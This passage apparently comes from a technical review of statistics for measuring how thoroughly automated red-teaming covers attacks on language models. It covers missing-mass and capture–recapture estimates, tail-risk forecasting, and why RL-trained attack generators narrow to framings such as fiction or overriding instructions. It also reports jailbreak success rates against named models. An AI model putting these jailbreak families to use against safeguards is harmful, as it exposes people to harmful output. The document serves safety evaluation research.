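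A guarantee requires a much wider margin. From inequalities that Kalai and Vempala collect, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ

missing mass ≤ f₁/n + 2.42 √(ln(2/δ)/n)

whatever the distribution. For 95% confidence and 100 attacks, the margin is 46 percentage points, so the upper limit is 46% for A and B and 55% for C. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 200,000 attacks. A small batch with no singletons is therefore encouraging, but it guarantees very little.

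Good and Turing also proposed a formula for the kinds already seen. It estimates the probability of a kind that appeared r times as (r + 1)fᵣ₊₁/(n fᵣ), where fᵣ is the number of kinds that appeared r times. C has no family with exactly two attacks, so the formula gives a probability of zero to the nine families that C produced only once. Users normally smooth the counts to avoid such results. In *Besting Good–Turing*, Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025) propose an estimator that doesn't need smoothing and recovers the whole distribution more accurately on English text and US census data. It would suit a team that wants the share of every family, but it is not designed specifically to estimate missing mass.

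### How many kinds remain

A missing mass of 1% could consist of one family or a thousand. The usual estimate of the number is Chao1, named after the statistician Anne Chao. Its bias-corrected form is

estimated number of kinds = kinds seen + f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1))

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. The simpler original adds f₁²/(2f₂), which is undefined when no kind appears twice. If all the rare kinds were equally probable, this term would equal the expected number of unseen ones. If their probabilities differ, more kinds usually remain, so Chao1 is better read as a rough lower limit. No estimator can provide an upper limit without further assumptions, since any number of kinds could be too rare to appear.

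| | Generator A | Generator B | Generator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families seen | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Families seen once | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Families seen twice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good–Turing estimate of missing mass | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Chao1, bias-corrected | 3 | 10 | 46 |
| Families absent from the batch | 7 | 0 | 0 |

C's estimate of 46 families is far too high, again because the batch is unusual. An average batch from C would contain 6.7 families, with 3.3 appearing once and 1.7 appearing twice, and the simpler formula would give the correct total of ten.

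Small changes in the labels can change Chao1 a lot. If a judge assigned two of C's nine rare attacks to the same family, C would have nine families, seven of them seen once and one seen twice, and the estimate would fall from 46 to 19.5. Labelling errors that wrongly give a few attacks their own families raise the estimate. A judge who must choose from a fixed list puts attacks of unlisted kinds into listed families, which artificially removes some singletons.

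The estimates also depend on how finely the evaluator divides attacks into kinds. If every wording counts as its own kind, nearly every attack is a singleton and the estimated missing mass is close to 100%, even for a generator that uses only one technique.

### An exhausted generator may have covered very little

The estimates for A are correct, because A's next attack will almost certainly come from one of its three families, and A would still have found only those three after a thousand attempts. Good–Turing and Chao1 describe what the same generator would produce next, under the same settings and against the same target, not what other attackers would produce.

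Ecologists call 1 − f₁/n the sample coverage, which is easy to confuse with coverage of the attack space. A has a sample coverage of 100% but covers 30% of the attack space.

The refining version of Damianakis and Psounis's system stopped finding new techniques early in its run, even though all 14 techniques it missed worked for other attackers on the same target. An evaluator who watched only this version could easily have concluded that the search was complete.

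Missing mass can still help decide how to spend a budget. When f₁/n is high, running the same generator longer should uncover more kinds of attack. When it is close to zero, the remaining money is better spent on a different generator.

For this purpose, n should count all attempts, including failures. If C needed 500 attempts to get its 100 successes, the chance that the next attempt succeeds with a new family is about 9/500, or 1.8%. If an attack can combine several techniques, f₁/n estimates the average number of new techniques per attempt, which may be higher than the chance of finding at least one.

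### Whose attacks make up the sample?

Böhme's *STADS* (2018) brought these estimators to software testing, specifically to fuzzing, in which one program runs another on many automatically generated inputs and records what happens. If each distinct behaviour counts as a species, f₁/n estimates the probability that the next input will cause a new behaviour, and testers can use this to decide when to stop.

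*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the idea to campaigns that have found no errors. An error would be a new species, so its probability can't exceed the missing mass. If a target has resisted every attack, an evaluator could similarly sort its replies into kinds and treat a harmful reply as a kind not yet seen. But if harmful replies are easy to recognise, the 3/n limit for events that never occurred is often tighter, because the missing-mass estimate, f₁/n, rises with each harmless reply of a kind seen only once.

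A fuzzer's missing mass depends on which inputs it generates. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same formula to reports from beta testers, so that the sample reflects how people use the software. A defect on the sign-in screen then matters more than ten behind an obscure menu.

The estimate f₁/n is an upper bound only on average, though they call it a conservative upper bound. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the true value was 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs a limit that holds 95% of the time must add a margin.

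Applied to a log of real attacks on a deployed model, the same calculation would estimate the probability that the next attack is of an unseen kind. This is closer to measuring coverage of probability mass than any estimate from a generator's output. The log has to record every encounter, because in a curated list with one entry per defect, every kind appears once and the estimate is 100%. Deduplicated jailbreak collections are unsuitable for the same reason.

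Repairs also change the estimate. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a defect to a closed door, because any defects in the code behind it can't appear until somebody fixes it. They therefore treat f₁/n as applying to only one version of the software. Blocking a family of attacks probably has a similar effect, since attackers who relied on it will try something else and old logs will no longer represent what the model faces.

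### Searches that learn from their finds

Good–Turing assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution. Most attack systems violate this because they use earlier results to choose the next attempt. The resulting estimate of how much has been missed can be too high or too low.

Suppose generator C is part of a search system that rewrites every successful attack once, and that each rewrite succeeds and stays in the same family. All nine singletons become pairs. The estimated missing mass falls from 9% to 0, and Chao1 falls from 46 to 10, although the system has found no new families.

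Now suppose the system discards any attack whose family it has already recorded, as an archive with one place per cell does. Ten attacks remain, each from a different family. The estimated missing mass is now 100%, and Chao1 gives 55 families. Rewarding novelty during a search has a milder version of this effect, because it makes repeats rarer than in independent draws.

One solution is to freeze the system after its search or training and draw a new sample without feedback. This measures the missing mass of the frozen generator, which may be narrower than the search that produced it. The other solution is to restart the search many times and treat each run as one draw. If f₁ is the number of families that occur in exactly one of R runs, f₁/R estimates how many new families another run would find on average. This estimate is valid even if the system adapts within each run, as long as no run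 learns from another. Repeating the search takes a lot of compute, though, and ten or twenty runs give only a rough estimate.

### Overlap between two generators

Comparing different generators can reveal attack families that one of them would never produce. Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two samples to estimate the size of a population. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas mention its use in software, where the overlap between the faults found by independent inspectors indicates how many a program contains.

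Suppose one attack generator finds 20 families, a second finds 15, and 12 families are in both lists. The first generator found 12 of the second's 15 families, or 80%. If those 15 are representative of the whole attack space, the first generator found about 80% of all families, so there are about 25 in total. The general formula is

estimated number of families = n₁n₂/m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers that each generator found and m is the number that both found.

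The estimate is too low if there are attack families that neither generator can write. Suppose there are another 25 such families. Neither list changes, so the estimate is still 25, but the true number is 50 and the first generator covers 40% of them rather than 80%. In the ten-family example, a second generator limited to the same three families as A would give an estimate of 3 × 3/3 = 3.

Families that are merely difficult for both generators cause the same bias. Suppose half of 100 families are easy and half are hard, and each generator finds an easy family with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1. Each generator then finds about 50 families, and about 41 are in both lists. The estimated total is 50 × 50/41, or about 61.

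Such correlations are likely between attack generators. Many are language models that learned from similar text and the same public jailbreaks, and safety training may make them avoid the same techniques. They may also share a judge that overlooks the same failures. Combining lists from a language model, a numerical optimiser and human testers should reduce these correlations, but a technique that nobody has thought of will be missing from all three lists.

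Figures from Damianakis and Psounis provide a small check on the formula. Their full system succeeded with 31 techniques and the three existing attackers together succeeded with 28, with 25 techniques common to both groups. The formula gives a total of 34.7, close to the 34 techniques on the list. But the labels came from that list, so neither group's count could include a technique outside it. The agreement shows only that the two groups missed techniques on the list roughly independently of each other.

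A small overlap is therefore more informative than a large one. If two generators each found 15 families but have only two in common, each has missed at least 13. If they have 14 in common, they may have found nearly everything, or they may be so alike that they miss the same families.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve shows how much an attacker has found after a given number of attempts. If it plots distinct families, f₁/n estimates its slope at the end. It can also plot goal coverage against budget.

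*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents such curves for agents. Its attacker, STING, breaks a harmful task into steps and pursues them in conversation. It tries up to ten strategies per scenario, with up to ten turns each, and stops at the first success. The test covered 44 harmful tasks, each worded four ways, for a total of 176 scenarios.

If dⱼ scenarios break at strategy j and rⱼ were still unbroken and under test before it, the share broken by strategy s is

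Dis(s) = 1 − (1 − d₁/r₁)(1 − d₂/r₂) … (1 − dₛ/rₛ)

This is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. Suppose 40 of 100 scenarios break at the first strategy, 20 others then drop out because of technical errors, and 10 of the remaining 40 break at the second. The estimated share that breaks is 1 − 0.6 × 0.75, or 55%. Dividing the 50 broken scenarios by all 100 gives 50%, because it counts the 20 that dropped out as if they had resisted. When every unbroken scenario runs to the full budget, the two methods give the same result.

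Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve by the sum of Dis(s) over all ten strategies, which they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery. Suppose two agents have the same final ASR by scenario, with 60% of scenarios broken after ten strategies. If all the successes against the first agent came at the first strategy, its sum is 6.0, and if those against the second came at a steady rate of 6% of scenarios per strategy, its sum is 3.3. An attacker needs far fewer strategies to reach 60% against the first agent.

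Of the five models tested, Qwen3-Next was the easiest to break and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the hardest, and the ranking was similar at every budget. The table shows a related score, from 0 to 100, for how fully the agent carried out the harmful task. X-Teaming is an older attacker designed for chatbots.

| Target | X-Teaming, 5 strategies | STING, 5 strategies | STING, 10 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
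| Qwen3-Next | 27.0 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.1 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.2 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

Doubling STING's budget raised the scores by only three to five points, while changing the attacker at the same budget raised them by 25 to 42. Someone who had run only X-Teaming would have thought Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost immune. A curve that levels off therefore reflects the attacker's limits as well as the target's. Because STING stops at the first success, its curves can't show how many different techniques would have worked in each scenario.

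### The chance of failure in use

A target that is vulnerable to fifty families of attack may fail less often than a target with a single weakness, if hardly anyone tries those fifty. Several methods estimate the chance of failure without measuring coverage, and each depends on an assumption about where the inputs come from.

The same query can produce a refusal on one occasion and a harmful reply on another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability of the harmful behaviour the query's elicitation probability, p. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they measure how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases, and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

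The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare they are. Suppose the top query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁴ and the top query in a thousand has p = 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries and 1.69 at 100,000, so the worst of 100,000 queries would cause the behaviour about 2% of the time.

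Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. In most experiments, p was the probability of one specific harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other harmful replies.

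They also forecast the chance that at least one query succeeds when each gets a single reply:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if every query nearly always fails. With 100,000 queries and p = 10⁻⁵ for each, it is 63%.

The forecasts can also help a red team choose between generators. In one test, the choice was between many queries from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one. The forecast correctly predicted the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the highest p differed by more than a factor of a hundred. Always picking the more common winner would have been right 54% of the time.

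The method requires test queries from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. Jones and colleagues note that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which would break this assumption. If the test queries came from generator A, the forecast would cover only A's three families, however far it extrapolated.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates p for a single query when it is too small to measure by plain sampling. The method alters the target's internal activations to create a version that gives harmful replies more often, samples replies from that version, and corrects for the difference by importance sampling over replies rather than attacks. Its estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It needed 500 samples to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴,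 at which 500 plain samples would include no harmful reply about 95% of the time. The evaluator has to supply the query, so the method can't find attacks that nobody has written.

Wu and Hilton's importance sampling works on inputs instead, and requires a known probability for each one. For future work, they suggest using the output of a separate generative model as the input distribution. They also note that any red-teaming method can supply the samples, as long as someone can compute the correction.

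Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a red team as a distribution over inputs. Even a team that has found no failure has some probability of finding one, and that probability could be estimated from the target model's internal structure. If a failure required 20 independent features to be active at once, and each were active in 1% of cases, its probability would be 10⁻⁴⁰, too low for sampling to detect in practice. In the centre's experiments, methods that use internal structure had not yet beaten importance sampling.

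| Method | What it estimates | Inputs it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | The highest p among many queries, or the chance that any of them succeeds | A sample from the distribution of queries in use |
| Angell and colleagues | The chance of a harmful reply to one query | The query itself |
| Wu and Hilton | The chance that a random input produces a given output | A distribution with a known probability for every input |

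All three probabilities can be small even when a target has many untested weaknesses. If a new family of attacks becomes popular after the test, the distribution of inputs changes and the old estimate no longer applies, even if the model has not changed.

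## Do attack generators narrow as they are trained, and can training prevent it?

Training changes the distribution of attacks a generator produces, so a coverage estimate made before training may be wrong afterwards. Rewarding a generator for successful attacks usually makes it succeed far more often, but also tends to make its attacks more alike.

### Why a reward for success favours repetition

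Let q(x) be the probability that the generator produces attack x, and s(x) the probability that the target then fails. Training on success alone maximises the average of s(x) over attacks drawn from q. An average can't exceed its largest value, so the generator scores best by always producing the attack most likely to succeed. If several attacks tie, using one of them scores as well as using them all.

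Many methods therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original language model, p₀, and maximise

E[s(x)] − λ KL(q ‖ p₀)

The best possible generator is then q(x) = p₀(x) exp(s(x)/λ)/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose p₀ divides its attempts equally among ten families of attacks, and attacks succeed 90% of the time in one family and 80% of the time in the other nine.

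| Penalty weight λ | Share of the best family | Share of each other family | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 10% | 10% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 8.5% | 82% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 0.6% | 89% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Without a penalty, the generator gains nine points of success rate but stops producing nine of the ten attack families. At λ = 0.02, it still produces all ten, but each of those nine appears only about once in 160 attempts.

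Chance also plays a part, because a generator learns only from the attacks it happens to produce. Several recent attackers use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the generator writes a group of attacks for the same harmful goal and each attack gets the score

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attacks with positive scores more likely. If one attack in a group of 16 succeeds, it scores 3.9 and each failure scores −0.26, so the update strongly favours the successful attack's family. Once all 16 attacks use the same trick and succeed, every score is zero, and nothing moves the generator back towards the families it has dropped.

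### Two early forms of the problem

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, added a diversity term to a generator that attacks image classifiers. It produces universal perturbations, faint patterns that make a classifier mislabel most of the photographs to which an attacker adds them. Earlier methods produced one pattern per run, and repeated runs ended at very similar patterns. The new generator turned ten random numbers into a pattern, and its loss for each photograph was

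−log(1 − c) − λd

where c is the classifier's remaining confidence in its original label, and d is the distance between its outputs for the same photograph with two different patterns. The second term rewards patterns that push one photograph towards different wrong labels.

| Weight λ of the diversity term | Photographs that changed label | Labels that make up 95% of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
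| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

The last column measures something close to what the second term optimises, so it mainly confirms that training optimised the loss as intended. It is weaker evidence that the patterns exploit different weaknesses, because a single pattern can produce many wrong labels on different photographs. The comparison also has no generator with λ = 0, so it doesn't show how narrow the output would be without the second term.

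For language models, Perez and colleagues compared four ways of generating questions that provoke offensive replies from a chatbot:

- **Zero-shot:** a language model continues a list of questions, with no examples. Half a million such questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time, or 18,444 failures.
- **Few-shot:** the prompt includes five of those questions, chosen at random but with a strong preference for ones that drew offensive replies. The success rate rose, while diversity stayed about the same.
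- **Supervised:** the model trains for one pass on the questions that worked. The success rate was similar to few-shot generation, but the questions were less diverse.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the supervised model trains further with a reward for offensive replies and a KL penalty. With the weakest penalty tested, more than 40% of questions succeeded.

Diversity was measured by Self-BLEU, but the narrowing under reinforcement learning was obvious without a score. 78% of the questions from the most successful version contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries.

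A generator can narrow without finding fewer kinds of failure in total. In a batch of 2,598 questions, the size used for the comparison, zero-shot generation would yield about 96 failures. The most successful trained generator would write about 570 questions without the dominant word. Those questions would yield about 21 failures at the zero-shot rate, or about 230 at the trained generator's overall rate. The published figures aren't enough to tell which estimate is closer, so it's unclear whether training lost other kinds of failure or only added many of one kind.

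### Token entropy did not restore variety

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvGRPO, a method that uses GRPO to train attackers, first against a fixed target and then alongside a defender that learns from the attacks. The best attacker, which could use up to five conversation turns, succeeded on 90% to 91% of the harmful requests in two public lists, AdvBench and HarmBench. But the attackers settled on a few framings. With only one turn, they almost always presented the harmful request as material for a thriller or crime novel.

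One possible remedy is to stop the generator's entropy from falling, as it tends to during training. Entropy here measures the uncertainty in the generator's choice of each next token. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of maintaining it. The first adds a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens, which set the attack's framing. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, rescales the influence of tokens that raise entropy and tokens that lower it in each update, so that their effects cancel. They trained three otherwise identical attackers for 200 steps and sampled eight attacks per goal.

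| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy-flow optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token, in nats | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more diverse) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean cosine distance within a goal | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus improved both diversity scores but lowered attack success by ten points. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the attacks, they found documentaries, screenplays and training courses alongside the novels, but judged that all of them hid the request inside a harmless fictional or professional setting. A slightly larger bonus made the text incoherent. A generator's next word can be very hard to predict even when it uses the same technique every time, so entropy per token is a poor proxy for variety of technique.

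A taxonomy that separates fiction from invented professional contexts would give the bonus some credit, though.

The experiment also does not show how much diversity the attackers lost, since the table has no untrained attacker for comparison. Part of the reward was for following the strategy described in the attacker's instructions rather than for success, and that part could itself have encouraged uniformity. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest training with several sets of instructions, but did not test this.

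They suspect that the narrow attacks also weakened the defender. After training against the larger attacker, the defender gave harmful replies to 4.7% of HarmBench prompts, the same rate as a defender trained with a competing method, AdvGame. On "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which look quite different from the attacks it had trained on, it failed 24% of the time, compared with 10% for AdvGame. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gap doesn't prove that narrow attacks were the cause.

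### The replication

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava of Microsoft tried to reproduce the narrowing with a design that avoids both problems. The reward was 1 if a classifier labeled the attack successful and 0 otherwise, the attacker's instructions described no strategies, and every measurement used the untrained attacker as its baseline. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft. Each round updated the attacker twice, then trained the defender to refuse attacks that had worked. Tava ran the 12-round experiment three times.

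After each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench behaviours (harmful requests) that it had not trained on. Let d_b(u) be the mean cosine distance between the valid attacks for behaviour b after update u. Attack Diversity Retention is

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

where both sums run over behaviours with at least two valid attacks before and after training, which was 25 of the 26. A value of 1 means that the attacks for a given goal differ as much as they did before training, and 0.75 means that a quarter of the spread has gone. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed only if the value and its whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75 and the attacker had become clearly more successful.

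| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR after 4 rounds | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 8 rounds | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ADR after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, matched for length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Goals broken at the first attempt, untrained | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Goals broken at the first attempt, after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 12 rounds. The success rates are for attacks on the original, untrained defender, so they reflect changes in the attacker, not the defender.

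Diversity first rose, to 1.41 in run 1 and 1.66 in run 2, before it fell. Run 1 stayed above its starting value for eight updates. Anyone who stopped the experiment after two or three updates would have concluded that training makes attackers more diverse. The later decline was uneven too, with run 1 falling to 0.66 after 16 updates and recovering to 0.83 after 18.

These fluctuations matter because Tava decided to stop the experiment after seeing that all three runs had intervals below 0.75 at update 22, though the budget was also a factor. Stopping at a favourable moment tends to exaggerate an effect. The final check used newly drawn attacks, but 47% to 74% of the texts matched ones from the previous checkpoint, so it provided little independent confirmation. Tava therefore treats the confidence intervals as nominal. The sets of goals reserved for a final test remain unused.

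Attack length accounts for part of the fall. Longer attacks have more similar embeddings even before training, and by the end of training the attacks were 1.2 to 2.1 times their original length. Comparing only pairs of similar length raises the final values to about 0.7. These are still clearly below 1, but none of the three intervals is entirely below 0.75. The correction is incomplete because the group of longest attacks has no upper length limit, and in two of the runs it contained at least 92% of the pairs late in training.

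A more basic problem is that ADR includes failed attacks. The untrained attacker almost never succeeded, so the comparison is between the spread of mostly failed attacks and that of attacks that often work. Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families by matching each to the most similar of seven short descriptions. Pooled over the three runs, the shares were as follows.

| Family | Untrained (20 successes) | First three updates (541) | Last three updates (5,616) |
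|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction or hypothetical | 0% | 14% | 63% |
| Change of format | 65% | 53% | 16% |
| Overriding instructions | 30% | 17% | 8% |
| Misleading context | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| The other three together | 5% | 5% | 2% |

One family clearly came to dominate, as a similar one did in AdvGRPO. But the untrained attacker had succeeded with only three families, while a random sample of 20 successes would contain four to five families if drawn from the early successes and about four if drawn from the late ones. Training therefore didn't reduce the number of working families below its starting point, even though the attacks for each goal became more alike.

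ADR also misses a large difference between the runs. At the last update, fiction made up 79% of successes in run 1 but only 32% in run 3, where three other families had between 17% and 30% each, yet the runs had similar ADR values (0.64 and 0.62). The family labels come from the same encoder as the distances, and nobody checked them by hand, so neither measure is conclusive on its own.

The replication is further evidence that narrowing occurs without a reward for following instructions. It doesn't show what causes the narrowing, because no run used a fixed defender or a different training method.

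### Rewards for novelty

The most direct remedy is to reward the generator for varied prompts. Hong and colleagues (2024) proposed one version, called curiosity-driven red teaming. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes its reward as combining attack success and a KL penalty with three further terms: an entropy bonus, a Self-BLEU term and a term for cosine distance from earlier prompts.

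Varied harmless text easily scores well on the novelty terms. When Lee and colleagues ran the method against Llama 2 7B Chat, it found no successful prompts, although its prompts had a mean cosine distance of 0.85, higher than those from their own method. The method had been trained to increase this distance. It found effective prompts against two models with little or no safety training, and reached a moderate balance between attack success and diversity against Llama 3.1 8B. Lee and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and better tuning might improve its results.

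In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel and colleagues (2024) give the generator a goal and reward attacks that differ from its past attempts. They remove the goal from the attacks' embeddings before comparing them, but superficial edits could still earn the reward, as happened with Wen and colleagues' RL-Hammer.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

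Lee and colleagues change what the generator aims for. In place of the highest average reward, it learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward. They use a generative flow network (GFlowNet) with the reward

R(x) = exp(E[log h(x, y)]/β) × p₀(x)^(1/γ)

where h(x, y) is a classifier's probability that the reply y is harmful, the average runs over the target's replies, and p₀(x) favours natural-sounding text. Training minimises the squared error

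(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

with Z learned along the way. If the error is zero for every text, then q(x) = R(x)/Z, and an attack with half the reward appears half as often instead of disappearing.

How much variety this preserves depends on β. Suppose again that ten families are equally large and equally natural, and that the classifier scores replies to one family 0.9 and replies to the others 0.8. The best family then gets 11% of attempts at β = 1, 27% at β = 0.1 and practically all at β = 0.01. With γ = 1, the ideal distribution has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. Lee and colleagues point out that, for text, a GFlowNet is equivalent to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Any practical advantage of the GFlowNet therefore probably comes from its search, which varies the sampling temperature and keeps learning from stored earlier prompts.

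The proportions also apply to texts rather than families, so a family with more effective wordings gets more attempts.

The GFlowNet alone was hard to tune, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. This stage collects all the first-stage prompts that scored well enough and trains the original language model on them, giving each equal weight. The table shows how often prompts from attackers trained against Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, succeeded against that model and two others.

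| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting, no training | 18.3% | 8.1% | 25.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 98.5% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 11.6% | 5.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 27.4% | 66.6% |

Reinforcement learning had the best result on its own target, using almost identical prompts every time. Those prompts failed completely on nine of the ten other models tested but worked on Mistral 7B. Success on another model is therefore only a rough sign of variety, because a single prompt can happen to work on both models.

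Lee and colleagues measure diversity by mean cosine distance, which the GFlowNet was not trained on. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the two-stage version combined a distance of 0.68 with a success rate of 63%. They didn't count techniques, but another experiment gives some indirect evidence about them. They trained a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the two-stage GFlowNet's prompts resisted the attackers based on reinforcement learning, but no other copy resisted the GFlowNet. The GFlowNet's prompts must have included something that the other training sets lacked, whether techniques or only subjects.

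### Separate rewards for strategy and content

*CoFiBreak* divides the diversity reward into a coarse part for strategies and a fine part for how the attack carries them out, because embedding similarity is much less sensitive to strategy than to goal. With one of the encoders tested, two prompts with the same goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.72. Changing the strategy lowered it to 0.65, while changing the goal lowered it to 0.35. An ordinary embedding reward would therefore be more than five times as large for a new goal as for a new strategy.

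For the coarse reward, a language model labels the strategies in every turn of the conversation. If pₖ is strategy k's share of the labels in one attack, and p̄ₖ is its average share in the group, then

coarse reward = −Σ pₖ log p̄ₖ + 0.3 Σ pₖ log pₖ

An attack that uses only one strategy scores 2.3 if that strategy has a 10% share in the group, but 0.22 if it has 80%. The fine reward is computed by removing the goal from each embedding, then measuring how far the attack is from the most similar attack in the group and from the nearest attacks from earlier in training. An attack must pass an effectiveness threshold to earn either reward, which is meant to prevent the failure seen with plain novelty rewards.

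Removing one part at a time gave the following results for 30 goals with five attempts each.

| Version | Success per attempt | Mean distance within a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.7% | 0.259 |
| Without the coarse reward | 57.3% | 0.235 |
| Without the fine reward | 60.0% | 0.177 |
| Without the effectiveness threshold | 41.3% | 0.321 |

The threshold matters most for success. Removing it produced the most diverse attacks in the table, but also the least useful. With so few goals, differences of less than ten points could be due to chance. The table also can't show whether the coarse reward produces more strategies, because its only measure of diversity is embedding distance, which favours the fine reward.

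The main diversity result has the same weakness. On AdvBench, *CoFiBreak* scored 0.363, about twice the 0.174 scored by SEMA, which has a similar success rate but was trained only on effectiveness. The score measures the distance between embeddings that exclude the goal, and the fine reward optimises nearly the same quantity.

A second, more convincing test labels the successful attacks with a separate taxonomy of 397 fine-grained strategies, which played no part in the reward, and compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. *CoFiBreak* used 1.9 times as many strategies as SEMA against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of which was the training target. The most common successful strategy was fictional framing against GPT-5-mini and requests for step-by-step instructions against the other two, so testing with an attacker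 that had narrowed to fiction would have understated the weaknesses of those two models.

The coarse reward still depends on a fixed list, so it gives no credit for inventing a strategy outside it.

### Drawing on a pool of techniques

Another option is to have people invent the techniques. WildTeaming collects harmful queries and jailbreak tactics from public sources and combines them at random. According to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*, Capital One's *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) uses the same queries and tactics but avoids both combining them at random and relying on an attacker that must discover everything by trial and error.

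Choosing combinations by their results is a bandit problem. Each combination has an unknown success rate, which the system can estimate only by trying that combination or similar ones. A bandit algorithm balances repeating combinations that have worked against trying those whose success rates are uncertain. If success is the only reward, the best long-run policy is still to repeat the best combination. Variety comes from the pool and the exploration, so it may shrink as the estimates become more certain. An evaluator can measure it fairly easily from the ingredients the system put into each instruction, though the attacker model may not follow them. But a technique missing from the pool will probably be missing from the attacks too.

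### Changing the target during training

*Active Attacks* addresses this problem by periodically giving the target more safety training. Once a generator has found prompts with a high reward, it gains little by exploring. The extra training lowers the reward for attacks that used to work, so the generator has to find different ones.

AdvGRPO and its replication also trained a defender against the attacks, but their attackers still narrowed. In the replication, the attacker's median success rate against the current defender rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. This suggests that the defender's training was too weak to make the dominant attacks fail, so the attacker was not pushed to replace them. A team that relies on a changing target should therefore replay old attacks after each round of safety training. If they still work, the changes to the target are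 putting little pressure on the generator to find new ones.

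## How can a coverage measure itself be tested?

Attack Diversity Retention barely distinguished two runs of Tava's replication that used very different mixes of attack families. An evaluator can test whether a measure detects such a difference by applying it to a case where the right answer is known.

### Data with known modes

GAN researchers often test coverage measures on artificial data. The simplest kind is a mixture of Gaussians, such as 25 small clusters of points in a five-by-five grid. A generated point usually counts towards a cluster if it lies within three standard deviations of the cluster's centre. The GAN has captured a cluster if at least one point, or some higher minimum number, counts towards it.

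Stacked MNIST has many more modes. Each image combines three random handwritten digits, one in each colour channel, which gives 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A classifier identifies the three digits in each generated image, and the evaluator counts how many of the 1,000 combinations appear.

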